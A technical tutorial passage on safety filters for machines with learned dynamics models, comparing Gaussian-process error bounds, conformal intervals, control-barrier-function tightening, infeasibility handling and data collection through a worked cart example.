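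One way to get a uniform bound is to stay with the random-function assumption and pay for many points. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, lay an imaginary grid with spacing τ over the region. If it has M points and each may fail with probability δ/M, all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Continuity covers the gaps between the points. The result is

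|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ)) · σ(x) + γ

for all x in the region. The extra term γ accounts for how much d, μ and σ can change between grid points.

For the wall, with 100 readings and δ = 0.01, a spacing of one millimetre is far too coarse, because the general formula for γ then gives more than 20 metres per second. This is mainly because the formula's limit on the change in σ grows with the number of readings and shrinks only with the square root of τ. But the spacing can be much finer, since nobody has to build the grid and M enters only through a logarithm. With a spacing of a tenth of a nanometre, γ is below 0.01 metres per second and the multiplier is 7.7, about twice the 3.7 from the crossing formula. With twelve states instead of one, the same spacing would give a multiplier of about 25.

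Computing γ also requires a Lipschitz constant for d, which is a bound on its slope. Lederer and colleagues suggest taking the constant from a simple physical model or deriving one from the kernel that holds with high probability. For the wall, their kernel formula gives about 620 per second, although a typical slope under that kernel is 2.5. The excess is harmless because γ multiplies the constant by τ, which is tiny. The important assumption is still that the residual is a draw from the chosen GP.

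### A uniform bound for one fixed function

A frequentist bound needs some other restriction on the residual, since a completely arbitrary function could do anything between two readings. The usual choice is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. This is the space of functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different states:

f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + c₂k(x, x₂) + …

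The squared norm ‖f‖² is the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs. The norm is large for functions that are tall or vary quickly compared with the length scale. For the cart's kernel, with a = 0.5, a push in the shape of a single kernel bump 0.3 high has a norm of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the norm is at most η, the function's height is at most ηa.

Castañeda and colleagues assume a known limit η on the norm of the error in dh/dt, and noise that never exceeds a known size. They then use

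β = √(2η² + 300κ ln³((N+1)/δ))

where N is the number of readings. The number κ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much N readings could reveal about the function if someone placed them as informatively as possible. The formula goes back to a 2010 theorem by Srinivas and colleagues on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, use it as well, with one GP for each of n states and a joint probability of (1 − δ)ⁿ. For twelve states and δ = 0.01 that is 89 per cent. They note that computing κ exactly is NP-hard, although a greedy approximation exists. They also assume Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so the older theorem does not strictly cover their case.

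For η = 1, κ = 10, N = 100 and δ = 0.01, the ratio (N+1)/δ is 10,100. Its logarithm is 9.22, and the cube of the logarithm is 784. Multiplying this by 300κ = 3,000 gives about 2.35 million, and the square root is about 1,530.

A multiplier of this size makes the learned model useless. If the cart takes all 100 readings at one spot, σ there falls to 0.005, but the margin is still 7.7 metres per second. The engineer already knew before taking any readings that the push was at most 1. Raising the norm limit η from 1 to 10 changes β by less than 0.1, because nearly all of β comes from the factor 300 and the cubed logarithm, both products of the proof method.

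Fiedler and colleagues report that control engineers commonly pick a constant β instead, and object that this loses every guarantee built on the theorem. They add that nobody can derive such a constant from properties of the real system. By contrast, the failure probability, noise level and norm limit in the formula each have a clear meaning.

### How far tighter bounds close the gap

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed most of the slack. Their multiplier is

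β = η + R√(2(κ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where R describes the size of the noise. The noise may be sub-Gaussian, which means that large values are at most as likely as under a Gaussian, so it no longer needs a hard limit. For the same η, κ and δ, and with noise scaled to R = 1, β is 6.6, less than a two-hundredth of the older value. The bound holds for all states and all numbers of readings together, even when an algorithm picks each new reading in the light of the earlier ones. A filter needs this, because its own decisions determine where the machine goes next.

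*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of multiplier in a CBF filter. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(n/δ) so that the bound covers all n equations of the dynamics at once. For twelve states, this raises β only slightly, from 6.6 to 7.0.

The information gain κ still refers to the most informative readings anyone could have taken. Fiedler and colleagues replace it with a quantity computed from the readings the machine actually took:

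β = η + R√(ln det(K + vI) + 2 ln(1/δ))

where K is the kernel matrix of the data and v is the larger of 1 and s², the noise variance used in the regression. The engineer can evaluate this only after collecting the data, but a filter needs it only then.

A test of the bound used 50 artificial functions of known norm, with 10,000 sets of 50 noisy readings for each. For a squared-exponential kernel, β averaged 4.20 at δ = 0.1 and 4.88 at δ = 0.0001. The interval contained the whole function in every trial, although the theorem allows a failure rate of up to 10% at δ = 0.1. So even this bound is wider than necessary for functions like these.

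The formula is wrong for small s², however, even though the theorem allows any positive value. The cart shows this with one reading. Suppose there is no push at all, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and s = R = 0.05. With η = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives β = 1.15 and a margin of 0.057 at the place of the reading. But the noise alone moves μ by more than that in about a quarter of cases, where the theorem allows 1 per cent. The noise term has to be divided by s:

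β = η + (R/s)√(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The two versions agree when s = 1. The corrected version is derived from a self-normalized inequality, which bounds the accumulated noise relative to a quantity that grows with the data. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) extended inequalities of this type to kernel regression in which s² need not match the true noise variance, and described the older bound for functions in an RKHS as "quite loose".

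The corrected formula greatly reduces the number of readings the cart needs. Suppose the cart stands at one spot and measures until its margin there is at most 0.1 metres per second, with η = 1 and δ = 0.01. The older formula requires about 6.2 million readings, which take 17 hours at 100 readings a second, while the corrected formula requires seven. Setting β = 2 requires only one, but six extra readings are few for a guarantee that covers every state and the whole run.

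*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) provides similar evidence from a neighbouring field, reporting that uncertainty sets from rigorous bounds were only slightly larger than those from common heuristics. For the noise term, *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a self-normalized inequality in which the limit on the noise variance may depend on past data. The technique it extends required a limit fixed in advance. This change should help when a sensor is noisier in some states than in others, but no inequality about noise can remove η, because η describes the function.

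### Why the norm limit is hard to check

The norm limit η barely affected the result in the older formula, but the newer formulas add it directly to the multiplier β. Raising η from 1 to 10 therefore increases Chowdhury and Gopalan's β from 6.6 to 15.6. The guarantees from these tighter proofs depend more on η, which engineers have no good way of finding.

The norm has no direct physical meaning, and it depends on the kernel. For example, the push might have a bump 0.3 high, shaped like a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.2. The bump's norm is 0.60 if the GP also uses a length scale of 0.2, and 0.74 if the GP uses 0.1. If the GP uses 0.3, the norm is infinite, because no finite-norm sum of wider bumps exactly reproduces a narrower one. An engineer who guesses the length scale slightly wrong can therefore make an assumption that no value of η satisfies.

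The cart's constant push of 0.3 also fails the assumption. Functions in the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel are so smooth that one which is constant over any stretch must be constant everywhere. They must also approach zero at large distances, so the only constant function among them is zero. Adding a constant to the kernel, say 0.25, fixes this and gives the push a norm of 0.6. But the engineer has to know to add it and would not find this out from the readings, because functions with finite norms under the original kernel can come arbitrarily close to 0.3 along the track.

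Data can show that η is too small but never that it is large enough, because the residual may contain a narrow spike of any norm between two readings. This is a problem for safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm tunes a machine's settings by experiment and tries only settings that a GP interval marks as safe. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a limit on the norm makes the algorithm overly cautious, while too low a limit may lead to unsafe experiments. It therefore estimates the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also does this, using a deliberate over-estimate, and gives a proof of safety for the resulting algorithm. The norm is then estimated rather than guessed, but any such procedure still has to assume something about the function where nobody has measured it.

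*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) calls the bound on the RKHS norm a central obstacle to real use, and its algorithm relies instead on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise. For the cart, suppose the push changes by at most 0.5 metres per second for each metre of track, and that readings are off by at most 0.05. One reading of 0.3 at x = 0.5 then puts the push at x = 0.8 between 0.1 and 0.5, whereas the GP's two-standard-deviation interval was −0.85 to 1.04. A Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate from data as an RKHS norm, as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out, but it has physical units. Someone who knows the floor can reason about how fast its slope changes, while hardly anyone has an intuition about its RKHS norm.

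*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that nobody can ensure that safe Bayesian optimisation algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a numerical norm bound. The same reasoning applies to a CBF filter that uses a GP bound. Even if its theorem is correct and its β is small enough to be practical, the stated probability holds only if the norm bound η is correct.

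### A bound without probabilities

If the noise has a hard limit, the error bound does not need a failure probability. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, build their filter on such a bound. They assume that each component of the residual has a norm of at most η and that no reading is off by more than s. Then, for every state x,

|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(η² + N − yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y) · σ(x).

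This bound comes from adding the squared norm of the true residual to the squared noise values, each divided by s². The residual contributes at most η² and the N noise values at most N, so the total cannot exceed η² + N. The smallest total consistent with the readings is yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, which the GP mean achieves. The difference between η² + N and this minimum limits how far the true residual can be from μ, and scaling that limit by σ(x) bounds the error at x.

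The bound is tight with one reading. For the cart's reading of 0.3 at x = 0.5, with η = 1, the multiplier is 1.28. The margin is 0.06 at x = 0.5 and 0.61 at x = 0.8, both less than two standard deviations. The multiplier can grow to √(η² + N) as readings accumulate. Gutierrez and Hoagg keep a fixed number of readings in the model and discard old ones, so with 100 readings and η = 1 the multiplier never exceeds about 10.

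Repeating a measurement at one spot eventually stops reducing the guaranteed margin. With N readings, σ falls in proportion to 1/√N, but the largest possible multiplier rises in proportion to √N, so the margin levels off at about 0.05, the size of the noise. It can't fall further because a sensor that always reads 0.05 too high satisfies the assumption, and no number of readings at that spot would reveal the error. A probabilistic bound can go lower because it assumes that noise averages out. For the cart, the deterministic margin is smaller up to about 25 readings at one spot, and the corrected probabilistic margin is smaller after that.

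The deterministic formula also provides a partial check on the assumptions behind it. If the quantity under the root becomes negative, η or s must be too small. One reading of 0.9 would show this for the cart with η = 1. A positive value does not show that η and s are large enough, for the reason given above.

Gutierrez and Hoagg describe the noise as Gaussian with standard deviation s and also as never larger than s. Their guarantee requires s to be a true upper limit. Gaussian noise exceeds its standard deviation about a third of the time, so an engineer who enters the standard deviation from a sensor's data sheet does not get the guarantee. If the readings come from differences between measured positions, s also has to include the error from the differencing.

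### Intervals from recent errors

Conformal prediction works for any model, including a neural network, and doesn't need a kernel or a norm. It sets the margin to a high quantile of the model's recent errors on data not used for training. Suppose there are 99 such errors and they are exchangeable with the next one, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The next error then has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99.

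Errors along a trajectory are not exchangeable, because the wind changes and neighbouring readings resemble each other. Pan and colleagues, whose neural network learns the residual in flight, therefore use a weighted version of conformal prediction. They number the past errors from 1 (oldest) to n (newest) and give error i the weight r^(n+1−i), with r between 0 and 1, so that recent errors count for more. The next error, which is still unknown, gets the weight 1 and is treated as infinite. The margin is the smallest value for which the errors at or below it carry at least a share 1 − δ of the total weight.

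Fast forgetting limits the confidence that this method can reach. The infinite error keeps a share of at least 1 − r, however long the history. With r = 0.9 that share is at least 10 per cent, so a 95 per cent margin would be infinite. The number of stored errors also limits confidence. Pan and colleagues clear these errors whenever a new version of the network arrives, twice a second. At 100 readings a second, they have at most about 50 errors, which cannot support more than 98 per cent confidence. In their simulations they aimed for 60 per cent.

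Weighting reduces the damage from drift but does not remove it. The general theorem for fixed weights subtracts a penalty from the coverage of 1 − δ. This penalty is a weighted sum of how much the distribution of the data would change if the next error were swapped with each earlier one. It is small when recent conditions resemble the next moment, but nobody can compute it without knowing how the residual drifts. Pan and colleagues state the coverage without this penalty. If a gust suddenly raises the push on the cart from 0.3 to 0.8, every stored error is small and the next one is 0.5. With a long history, r = 0.98 and a 95 per cent target, the margin catches up after only two bad readings, but both come at the start of the gust, when the filter most needs its margin.

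The errors are also uncertain, because no sensor measures the residual directly. Pan and colleagues calculate it, as in the cart example, from a derivative estimated from successive states. At 100 readings a second, position errors of up to one millimetre can put this estimate off by 0.2 metres per second, two thirds of the cart's push. Random noise like this mostly makes the margin too wide. A systematic error is worse, because the network can learn it and the stored errors will then look small. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the interval is only as valid as the derivative estimate.

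They offer an alternative that compares predicted and measured states and so avoids the derivative. If q bounds the error in the predicted state, the error in the residual is at most

½(L₁v₁ + L₂v₂) + (L₂ + 2)q.

Here L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants of the true and the learned residual, and v₁ and v₂ bound the speeds of the true and the predicted trajectory. For a cart with both constants at 0.5 and both speed bounds at 1, the margin is at least 0.5 even if every predicted state is perfect. L₁ again has to be assumed, because it is a property of the unknown function. The proof also covers a window one time unit long, so q has to bound the prediction error over a full second if time is in seconds. Over a step of a hundredth of a second, an error of 0.5 in the push moves the cart by only 5 millimetres, so a q taken from such steps would make the margin far too small.

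Either way, the interval's guarantee applies to only one future moment. Pan and colleagues present their controller as safe at all times with the chosen confidence, but coverage at each moment does not guarantee this, for the same reason as with two standard deviations. Dividing the failure probability among the time steps is impractical here, because a one-minute run has 6,000 steps and a 1 per cent chance of failure over the whole run would require about 600,000 stored errors.

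It works better to treat each run as a single observation. The margin is then the largest error recorded in any of 19 earlier runs. If the next run is exchangeable with those, the margin holds throughout it with probability 95 per cent. Exchangeability is hard to satisfy because the margin changes where the filter lets the machine go, so the earlier runs should already have used a margin of about the same size.

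## Putting the error bound into the filter

All of these methods produce an interval for the residual at the current state. If the interval contains the true residual, an action is safe as long as it satisfies the barrier condition for the worst value in the interval. For the cart, the worst value is the strongest push towards the boundary, μ + m, where m is the margin, usually βσ. Putting this in place of d gives the tightened condition

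u ≤ α(1 − x) − μ − m.

At x = 0.8, with α = 2, the exact speed limit is 0.1. Suppose that early in a run the model gives μ = 0.2 with a margin of 0.15. The filter then permits a speed of 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. After more readings, with μ = 0.28 and a margin of 0.04, it permits 0.08. The filter's conservatism, measured as the difference between the exact limit and the permitted speed, falls from 0.05 to 0.02 metres per second.

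The difference equals μ + m − d, the part of the margin left over after covering the error in the prediction. It can't be computed while the cart is running, because that requires the true d, but it is at most 2m if the interval contains d. Dividing the difference by α gives the length of unused track. If μ and m were the same everywhere, the cart would stop 2.5 centimetres short of the line with the first model and 1 centimetre short with the second. The plain worst-case filter stopped it 35 centimetres short.

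With several states, the worst residual also depends on h. If each entry d_i lies within m_i of its prediction μ_i, the lowest possible value of ∇h·d is

∇h·μ − Σ |∂h/∂x_i| m_i.

In their 2023 paper, Capone and colleagues use a simpler bound, the steepest slope of h anywhere multiplied by the combined length of all the margins. This bound is never smaller than the sum above. In the cruise-control example, where h is the gap minus 1.8 times the speed and the acceleration is uncertain, the sum is 1.8 times the acceleration's margin and the simpler bound is 2.06 times that margin. The difference can be much larger when h is steep in some places and flat in others.

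The tightened filter is still a quadratic program as long as only d(x) is uncertain. The state is fixed at each decision, so the prediction and the margin are just two numbers. Write μ_h for the predicted error in dh/dt and m_h for its margin. The condition becomes

L_f₀h + L_g₀h u + μ_h − m_h + αh ≥ 0

which is linear in u, and the closed-form solution for a single constraint still applies once μ_h − m_h is added to s.

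### When the effect of the action is uncertain

If g is uncertain too, the margin depends on the action. With the affine dot product kernel, the predicted error in dh/dt is linear in u and its variance is yᵀC(x)y, where y = (1, u). Collect the predicted terms into v(x), the left side of the barrier condition at u = 0, and w(x), the effect of the action on dh/dt. The tightened condition is then

v(x) + w(x)ᵀu ≥ β√(yᵀC(x)y).

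The square root is the length of a vector that depends linearly on u. A constraint that keeps such a length at or below another linear expression is called a second-order cone constraint, and minimising the change to the proposed action under one is a second-order cone program. When u is a single number, the left side of the constraint plotted against u is a straight line. The right side is one branch of a hyperbola, which opens upwards and approaches a straight line on each side. The filter permits the actions for which the line is on or above the curve.

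Dhiman and colleagues derive the same kind of program by requiring the barrier condition to hold with probability at least p under the GP. Since the left side of the condition is Gaussian for a given action, its mean must be at least its standard deviation times a factor that depends on p. For p = 0.5 that factor is zero, and the program reduces to the ordinary quadratic program with the GP mean as its model. A filter that uses only the GP mean therefore has an even chance, under the GP, of violating the condition whenever it intervenes.

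Suppose the model for the cart with an unknown gain error, dx/dt = (1 + b)u + d, is fitted to the ten readings at a command of 0.5 from the earlier table. If the push and the gain are constant along the track and the noise averages out, the model predicts d = 0.29 and b = 0.02, where the true values are 0.3 and 0. With β = 2, the largest command the cone program permits at x = 0.5 is 0.64, close to the exact limit of 0.70. At the boundary it is −0.77, while the exact limit is −0.30. The gap at the boundary comes from the large σ for hard reversing in the earlier table.

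The cone program is avoidable in some systems. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, bound the errors in f and g separately. For the cart this gives

(1 + b̂)u + m_b|u| ≤ α(1 − x) − d̂ − m_d

where b̂ and d̂ are the predictions and m_b and m_d their margins. If the predicted gain 1 + b̂ is larger than m_b, the left side always increases with u, in spite of the absolute value. The constraint is then a plain upper limit on u, and the filter is a quadratic program again. The method needs a known positive lower bound on the true gain, and it covers several actions only if each has its own separate effect.

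Bounding the errors in d and b separately can make the filter more restrictive than necessary. In the example with ten equal readings, it lowers the limit at x = 0.5 from 0.64 to 0.36. The ten readings fix d + 0.5b very accurately, so errors in d and b nearly cancel at a command of 0.5, but separate margins add up as if both errors could be at their worst together. At the boundary, both methods give a limit of −0.77 because the errors do add up when the command is negative.

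### When no action satisfies the condition

Suppose that the cart has almost no data near x = 0.8, so that μ = 0.2 with a margin of 1.2, and that its motor accepts only commands between −0.5 and 0.5. The tightened condition requires

u ≤ 0.4 − 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0

which the motor cannot deliver. The program is infeasible, meaning that it has no solution. Yet the cart is in no danger. The exact limit is still 0.1, so every command from −0.5 to 0.1 is safe, but the model is too uncertain to establish this.

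If μ and the margin are constant along the track, the program is feasible up to x = 0.55 and infeasible beyond. Raising α to 10 keeps it feasible up to x = 0.91, but no value of α helps at the boundary, because α multiplies h, which is zero there. A higher α only lets the cart get closer to the boundary, and approach it faster, before the program becomes infeasible.

The filter can become infeasible even without limits on the action. If a second wall stands half a metre behind the first, the cart has to stay between x = 0.5 and x = 1. The first wall sets an upper limit on u and the second a lower one, and the margin tightens both. With α = 2, no command satisfies both limits once the margin exceeds 0.5, although the filter could satisfy either alone. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) shows the same kind of conflict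 for vehicles with limited acceleration, even without a learned model. The paper defines a number whose sign indicates exactly whether some allowed action satisfies all the constraints together. Its controller predicts this number one time step ahead for nine candidate actions. Among the candidates that leave enough room to satisfy the constraints, it picks the one closest to the task. If none does, it picks the one that leaves the most room. It then solves the usual quadratic program.

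A quadratic program with a single barrier constraint and no action limits always has a solution, provided that the action affects h. Castañeda and colleagues (2021) point out that a cone program may still have no solution under these conditions, because a larger action also increases the margin. In their cruise-control simulation, they stopped each run of the learned filter when its program became infeasible or the car became unsafe, and infeasibility always came first. They attribute this to the 95 per cent error bound. The result suggests that infeasibility can serve as an early warning.

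### A condition for feasibility

The picture of the line and the hyperbola shows when a solution must exist. If the line is steeper than the arms of the hyperbola, it rises above the curve sooner or later, however large the uncertainty at u = 0. For several actions, let Σ̄(x) be the block of C(x) that describes how uncertainty grows with the action. The program is feasible if there is a direction e for which

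|w(x)ᵀe| > β√(eᵀΣ̄(x)e).

In words, there must be some direction in which the action's predicted effect on h outweighs the growth of the uncertainty. Castañeda and colleagues state this as a test on one number. The smallest eigenvalue of

β²Σ̄(x) − w(x)w(x)ᵀ

must be negative, and the eigenvector that belongs to it gives a suitable direction. A program can check this at every time step before it solves for the action. An equivalent form is wᵀΣ̄⁻¹w > β², which needs no eigenvalues. The condition also ensures that the filter's output varies smoothly enough with the state for the invariance theorem to apply, as long as the data set stays fixed and the model's functions are smooth.

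For the cart, the condition is that the predicted gain exceeds β times the standard deviation of b. With ten readings at 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.196 and the predicted gain is 1.02. With β = 2, the threshold is 0.39 and the cart passes. With β = 6, roughly the size of the multiplier in Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound, the threshold is 1.18 and the cart fails. If five of the readings are at −0.5 instead, the threshold for β = 6 falls to 0.19 and the cart passes.

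This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the line is less steep than the arms of the hyperbola, it may still cross the curve, but only over a bounded range of actions. The 2021 paper gives an exact test for this case as well, but a filter that relies on it can soon run out of permitted actions. For the cart with β = 6 and ten equal readings, the program is feasible up to about x = 0.58. Just before that point, it permits only commands close to 0.36, which drive the cart towards the boundary. A command of zero, which would keep the cart still, is ruled out because the model's uncertainty is greater there than near 0.5. The filter therefore has to move the cart forward, and the program becomes infeasible a moment later.

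The problem is feasible at each state up to that point, but it may not be feasible at the next. Castañeda and colleagues warn about such cases in their 2022 paper, so they try to maintain the stronger condition at all times, even far from the boundary.

*Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the analysis to barriers of higher relative degree, such as position limits on a machine driven by force. Like Castañeda and colleagues' work, it gives an exact condition, a necessary condition, and a sufficient condition.

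### Why action limits weaken these results

The proof of the sufficient condition relies on making the action as large as necessary in the good direction, which a real motor may not be able to do. With β = 2, the cart passes the feasibility test both with ten equal readings and with five readings at 0.5 and five at −0.5. It passes comfortably with the ten equal readings, but the cone program then requires a command of −0.77 at the boundary and has no solution there if the motor's limit is −0.5. With the split readings, the required command is −0.34, which the motor can deliver.

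The exact condition for high-order barriers has the same weakness, because it requires only that some action exist, however large. Lederer and colleagues similarly object that earlier filters that learn online may need arbitrarily large actions to stay feasible while collecting data, so their guarantees no longer hold once actions are limited.

Their own analysis includes the limit. If the predicted gain is always at least 1 + ε times its error bound, their formula gives an action limit that is large enough for the filter to stay feasible, and this limit grows in proportion to 1/ε. The cart shows why. At the boundary it has to reverse at

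(d̂ + m_d)/(1 + b̂ − m_b)

and the denominator goes to zero as the gain's margin approaches the gain itself. A model that only just passes the feasibility test may therefore need an extremely powerful motor.

Capone and colleagues instead assume that at every state some action within the limits exceeds the true barrier condition by a fixed reserve ε. At the boundary, the cart's best command gives dh/dt = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so its reserve there is 0.2. If the interval contains the true push d, its upper end is at most d + 2m, so a margin m of at most ε/2 = 0.1 guarantees that the program is feasible. This bound on the margin is a useful target for learning, but the engineer has to assume ε because calculating it would require the true dynamics.

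The problem can remain even with a perfect model. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) studies a filter whose permitted region shrinks on a schedule until a deadline. Under the paper's assumptions, the filter's optimization program is feasible throughout if actions are unlimited. When actions are limited, a weaker actuator needs a later deadline, because no available action can keep up with a region that shrinks too quickly.

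### What to do when the program is infeasible

A filter has to send some command at every time step, so the engineer must decide in advance what happens when the program has no solution. A common choice is a slack variable s ≥ 0, which relaxes the barrier condition at a price:

minimise (u − u_nom)² + ρs² subject to u ≤ limit + s.

The weight ρ determines how heavily slack is penalized. The program now always has a solution, but the barrier condition is no longer guaranteed. With this quadratic penalty, the filter uses slack even when it doesn't need to. Suppose the controller proposes 0.4 and the tightened limit is 0.05. The command then exceeds the tightened limit by 0.35/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 1 the filter sends 0.225, more than twice the exact limit of 0.1, even though commands within the tightened limit were available. With ρ = 100 the excess is below 0.004. A penalty proportional to the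 slack s avoids this problem if its weight is high enough, here at least 0.7. So does adding slack only when the strict program has no solution.

The engineer should relax only the constraints that the filter can be allowed to violate. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) puts slack on the learned barrier constraints but not on the actuator limits, so the slack cannot produce a command outside those limits. Castañeda and colleagues instead keep the barrier constraint strict and relax only the stability constraint, which steers the system to its goal. Their program may therefore have no solution, but any action it returns satisfies the tightened barrier condition.

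If the slack never exceeds some value s_max, the system stays in the enlarged set h ≥ −s_max/α, and Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for their learning agent. However, action limits may prevent any such bound. In the infeasible example with a margin of 1.2, the filter with a high penalty sends −0.5 at x = 0.8 and uses a slack of 0.5. It would need a slack of 0.9 at x = 1 and 1.1 at x = 1.1. At the edge of any enlarged set, the slack needed exceeds that set's s_max by 0.9. The cart would still be safe, because the true push is only 0.3 and a command of −0.5 moves it back at 0.2 metres per second, but the engineer could not have proved this from the interval.

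A backup controller can keep the guarantee by taking over when the program fails, provided its safety is proven without relying on the learned model. For the cart, the backup could be full reverse, which works if the push is known never to exceed 0.5. The engineer could also use that limit to cap the upper end of the learned interval at 0.5. The program would then always be feasible, since even at the boundary it requires no more than full reverse. If the engineer knows only that the push is at most 1, neither method helps, because a push that large would overpower the motor. The backup's guarantee therefore depends on prior knowledge and covers only the states from which the backup is proven to work. The backup direction of Castañeda and colleagues doesn't meet the requirement of independence, since it comes from the same learned model and would be wrong whenever that model's error bound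 is.

Dhiman and colleagues suggest using infeasibility as a signal to hand control to a human or to supply more training data. They note that a safe action may still exist at that point, because their constraint is conservative. Handing over control works only if the human has time to react and knows which action is safe, which the model cannot determine at that point.

The remaining option is a smaller safe set, chosen so that the machine never gets into a state where it lacks the power to stay safe. Moving the cart's line from x = 1 to x = 0.9 doesn't achieve this, because a constant push is just as strong at the new line. It only provides 10 centimetres in which an overshoot does no harm. The method works better for the cart with mass, where the action is an acceleration and the engineer can remove high speeds from the safe set. Suppose the motor can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared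 and the push adds at most d_max to the acceleration. The cart can always stop in time if

v ≤ √(2(0.5 − d_max)(1 − x)).

At x = 0.8, this allows a speed of 0.14 metres per second if the push is at most 0.45, and 0.28 if it is at most 0.3. The guarantee holds in full within the smaller set, but it no longer covers a cart that starts above the speed limit. The engineer can relax the limit as the learned bound on the push falls, because every state in the old set is also in the new one. Tightening it again is riskier, since the cart may already be moving faster than the new limit.

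## Collecting data so that a safe action always exists

All of these fallbacks have drawbacks, and the cart would rarely need one if its model had the right data. The filter has to reverse the cart at the boundary, so the model needs data on how the cart responds to reverse commands. Normal operation may never produce that data. A controller driving the cart forward sends commands near 0.5 all day, so the cart first reverses when the filter already depends on reversing to keep it safe.

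A single reading can matter a lot for the cart with an unknown push and an unknown gain. Suppose both are constant along the track, the model has ten readings at a command of 0.5, and β = 5. The predicted gain is 1.02 and β times its standard deviation is 0.98, so the cart just passes the feasibility test from the previous section, but at the boundary the filter would need a command of about −18. One more reading at −0.5, taken anywhere on the track, reduces β times the standard deviation to 0.25 and changes the required command to −0.55.

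### Braking before it is necessary

Castañeda and colleagues built their 2022 algorithm around such readings. It repeats these steps while the machine runs:

1. Compute λ, the smallest eigenvalue from the feasibility test. While it is negative, its eigenvector gives a safe direction for the action.
2. If λ is below a threshold slightly under zero, solve the cone program and apply its action as usual.
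3. If λ has reached the threshold, apply an action along the safe direction instead, measure the response and add the reading to the GP.
4. At fixed intervals, add an ordinary reading as well, so that the model also improves for the actions the controller prefers.

The trigger does not depend on the distance to the boundary. In the cart example λ is −0.085, so with a threshold of −0.1 the cart would briefly reverse even if it were a hundred metres from the line.

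By the theorem, the system stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. The main step of the proof is to show that λ stays negative along the whole trajectory. Between readings λ changes continuously, so it must reach the threshold before it reaches zero. A safe direction still exists at that point, and a strong enough action along it leaves almost no uncertainty about the response in that direction, which lowers λ again. The cone program therefore always has a solution, a property called recursive feasibility.

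The proof assumes that h is a CBF for the true system and that λ is negative at the start. With no data, λ is negative only if the nominal gain exceeds β times the prior standard deviation of its error. For the cart, the gain is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so β must be below 5. The barrier function must also have relative degree one, which excludes position limits on machines driven by force. The learned model's predicted effect of the action on h must never be zero, and a new reading must not turn the predicted safe direction perpendicular to the old one. Nobody can check these last two assumptions in advance, because they depend on readings the machine has not yet taken.

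The simulation is a cruise-control problem in which the nominal model has errors in the car's mass and rolling resistance. The car starts at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a car that drives at a steady 14. Its target speed is 24, and it must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. For the first several seconds it does not need to brake. A filter that used the nominal model violated the gap requirement. A filter that learned from scheduled readings alone also failed, because λ soon became positive and the program had no solution once the gap began to matter. The full algorithm started without data and kept the gap throughout, but it tapped the brake briefly several times while the road ahead was still clear. When Castañeda and colleagues gave it informative data beforehand, it never needed to tap the brake.

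That last run suggests that the easiest remedy for a real car is to test the brakes before setting off. The barrier function also accounts only for the car in front, so the brake taps could surprise a driver behind.

### Fixed time steps and limited actions

The proof places no limit on the size of the measuring action and assumes that computation is instantaneous. Lederer and colleagues address both points for systems in which the unknown terms enter the dynamics through the same channel as the action. In their simulations of the cart, a new measurement is triggered when the ratio of the predicted gain to its margin falls to 1.2, and is meant to raise that ratio to at least 1.7.

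The method calculates in advance how strong the measuring command must be. If the filter's own command is strong enough, the cart uses it; otherwise the cart sends a command of the required strength in the safe direction. For example, if the cart's true gain is known to be at least 0.5, the predicted gain may still be lower than the true one by the whole margin, so keeping the ratio of predicted gain to margin at 1.7 or above requires a margin of at most 0.5/2.7 = 0.185. (The paper divides by 1.7 instead, which guarantees a ratio of only 0.7.) With β = 5 and no other data, a single reading makes the margin this small only if the command is at least 13 metres per second. Eight readings, half at 0.5 and half at −0.5, would also be enough.

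The single command has to be so large because the calculation ignores all earlier readings, and without them only a very strong command makes the gain's effect distinguishable from the unknown push. Lederer and colleagues also state that a reading at a command of zero gives no information about the gain, which is true of a first reading. But after ten readings at 0.5, a reading at zero halves the standard deviation of the gain, from 0.196 to 0.093, because it measures the push alone. A filter with a weak motor should therefore choose commands that differ from those it has already tried.

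The gap between 1.2 and 1.7 also ensures a minimum time between updates, because the ratio has to fall by 0.5 before the next reading and can fall only at a limited rate. Without the gap, the trigger might fire again immediately after each reading, and in theory infinitely often within a finite time (Zeno behaviour), which no computer could carry out.

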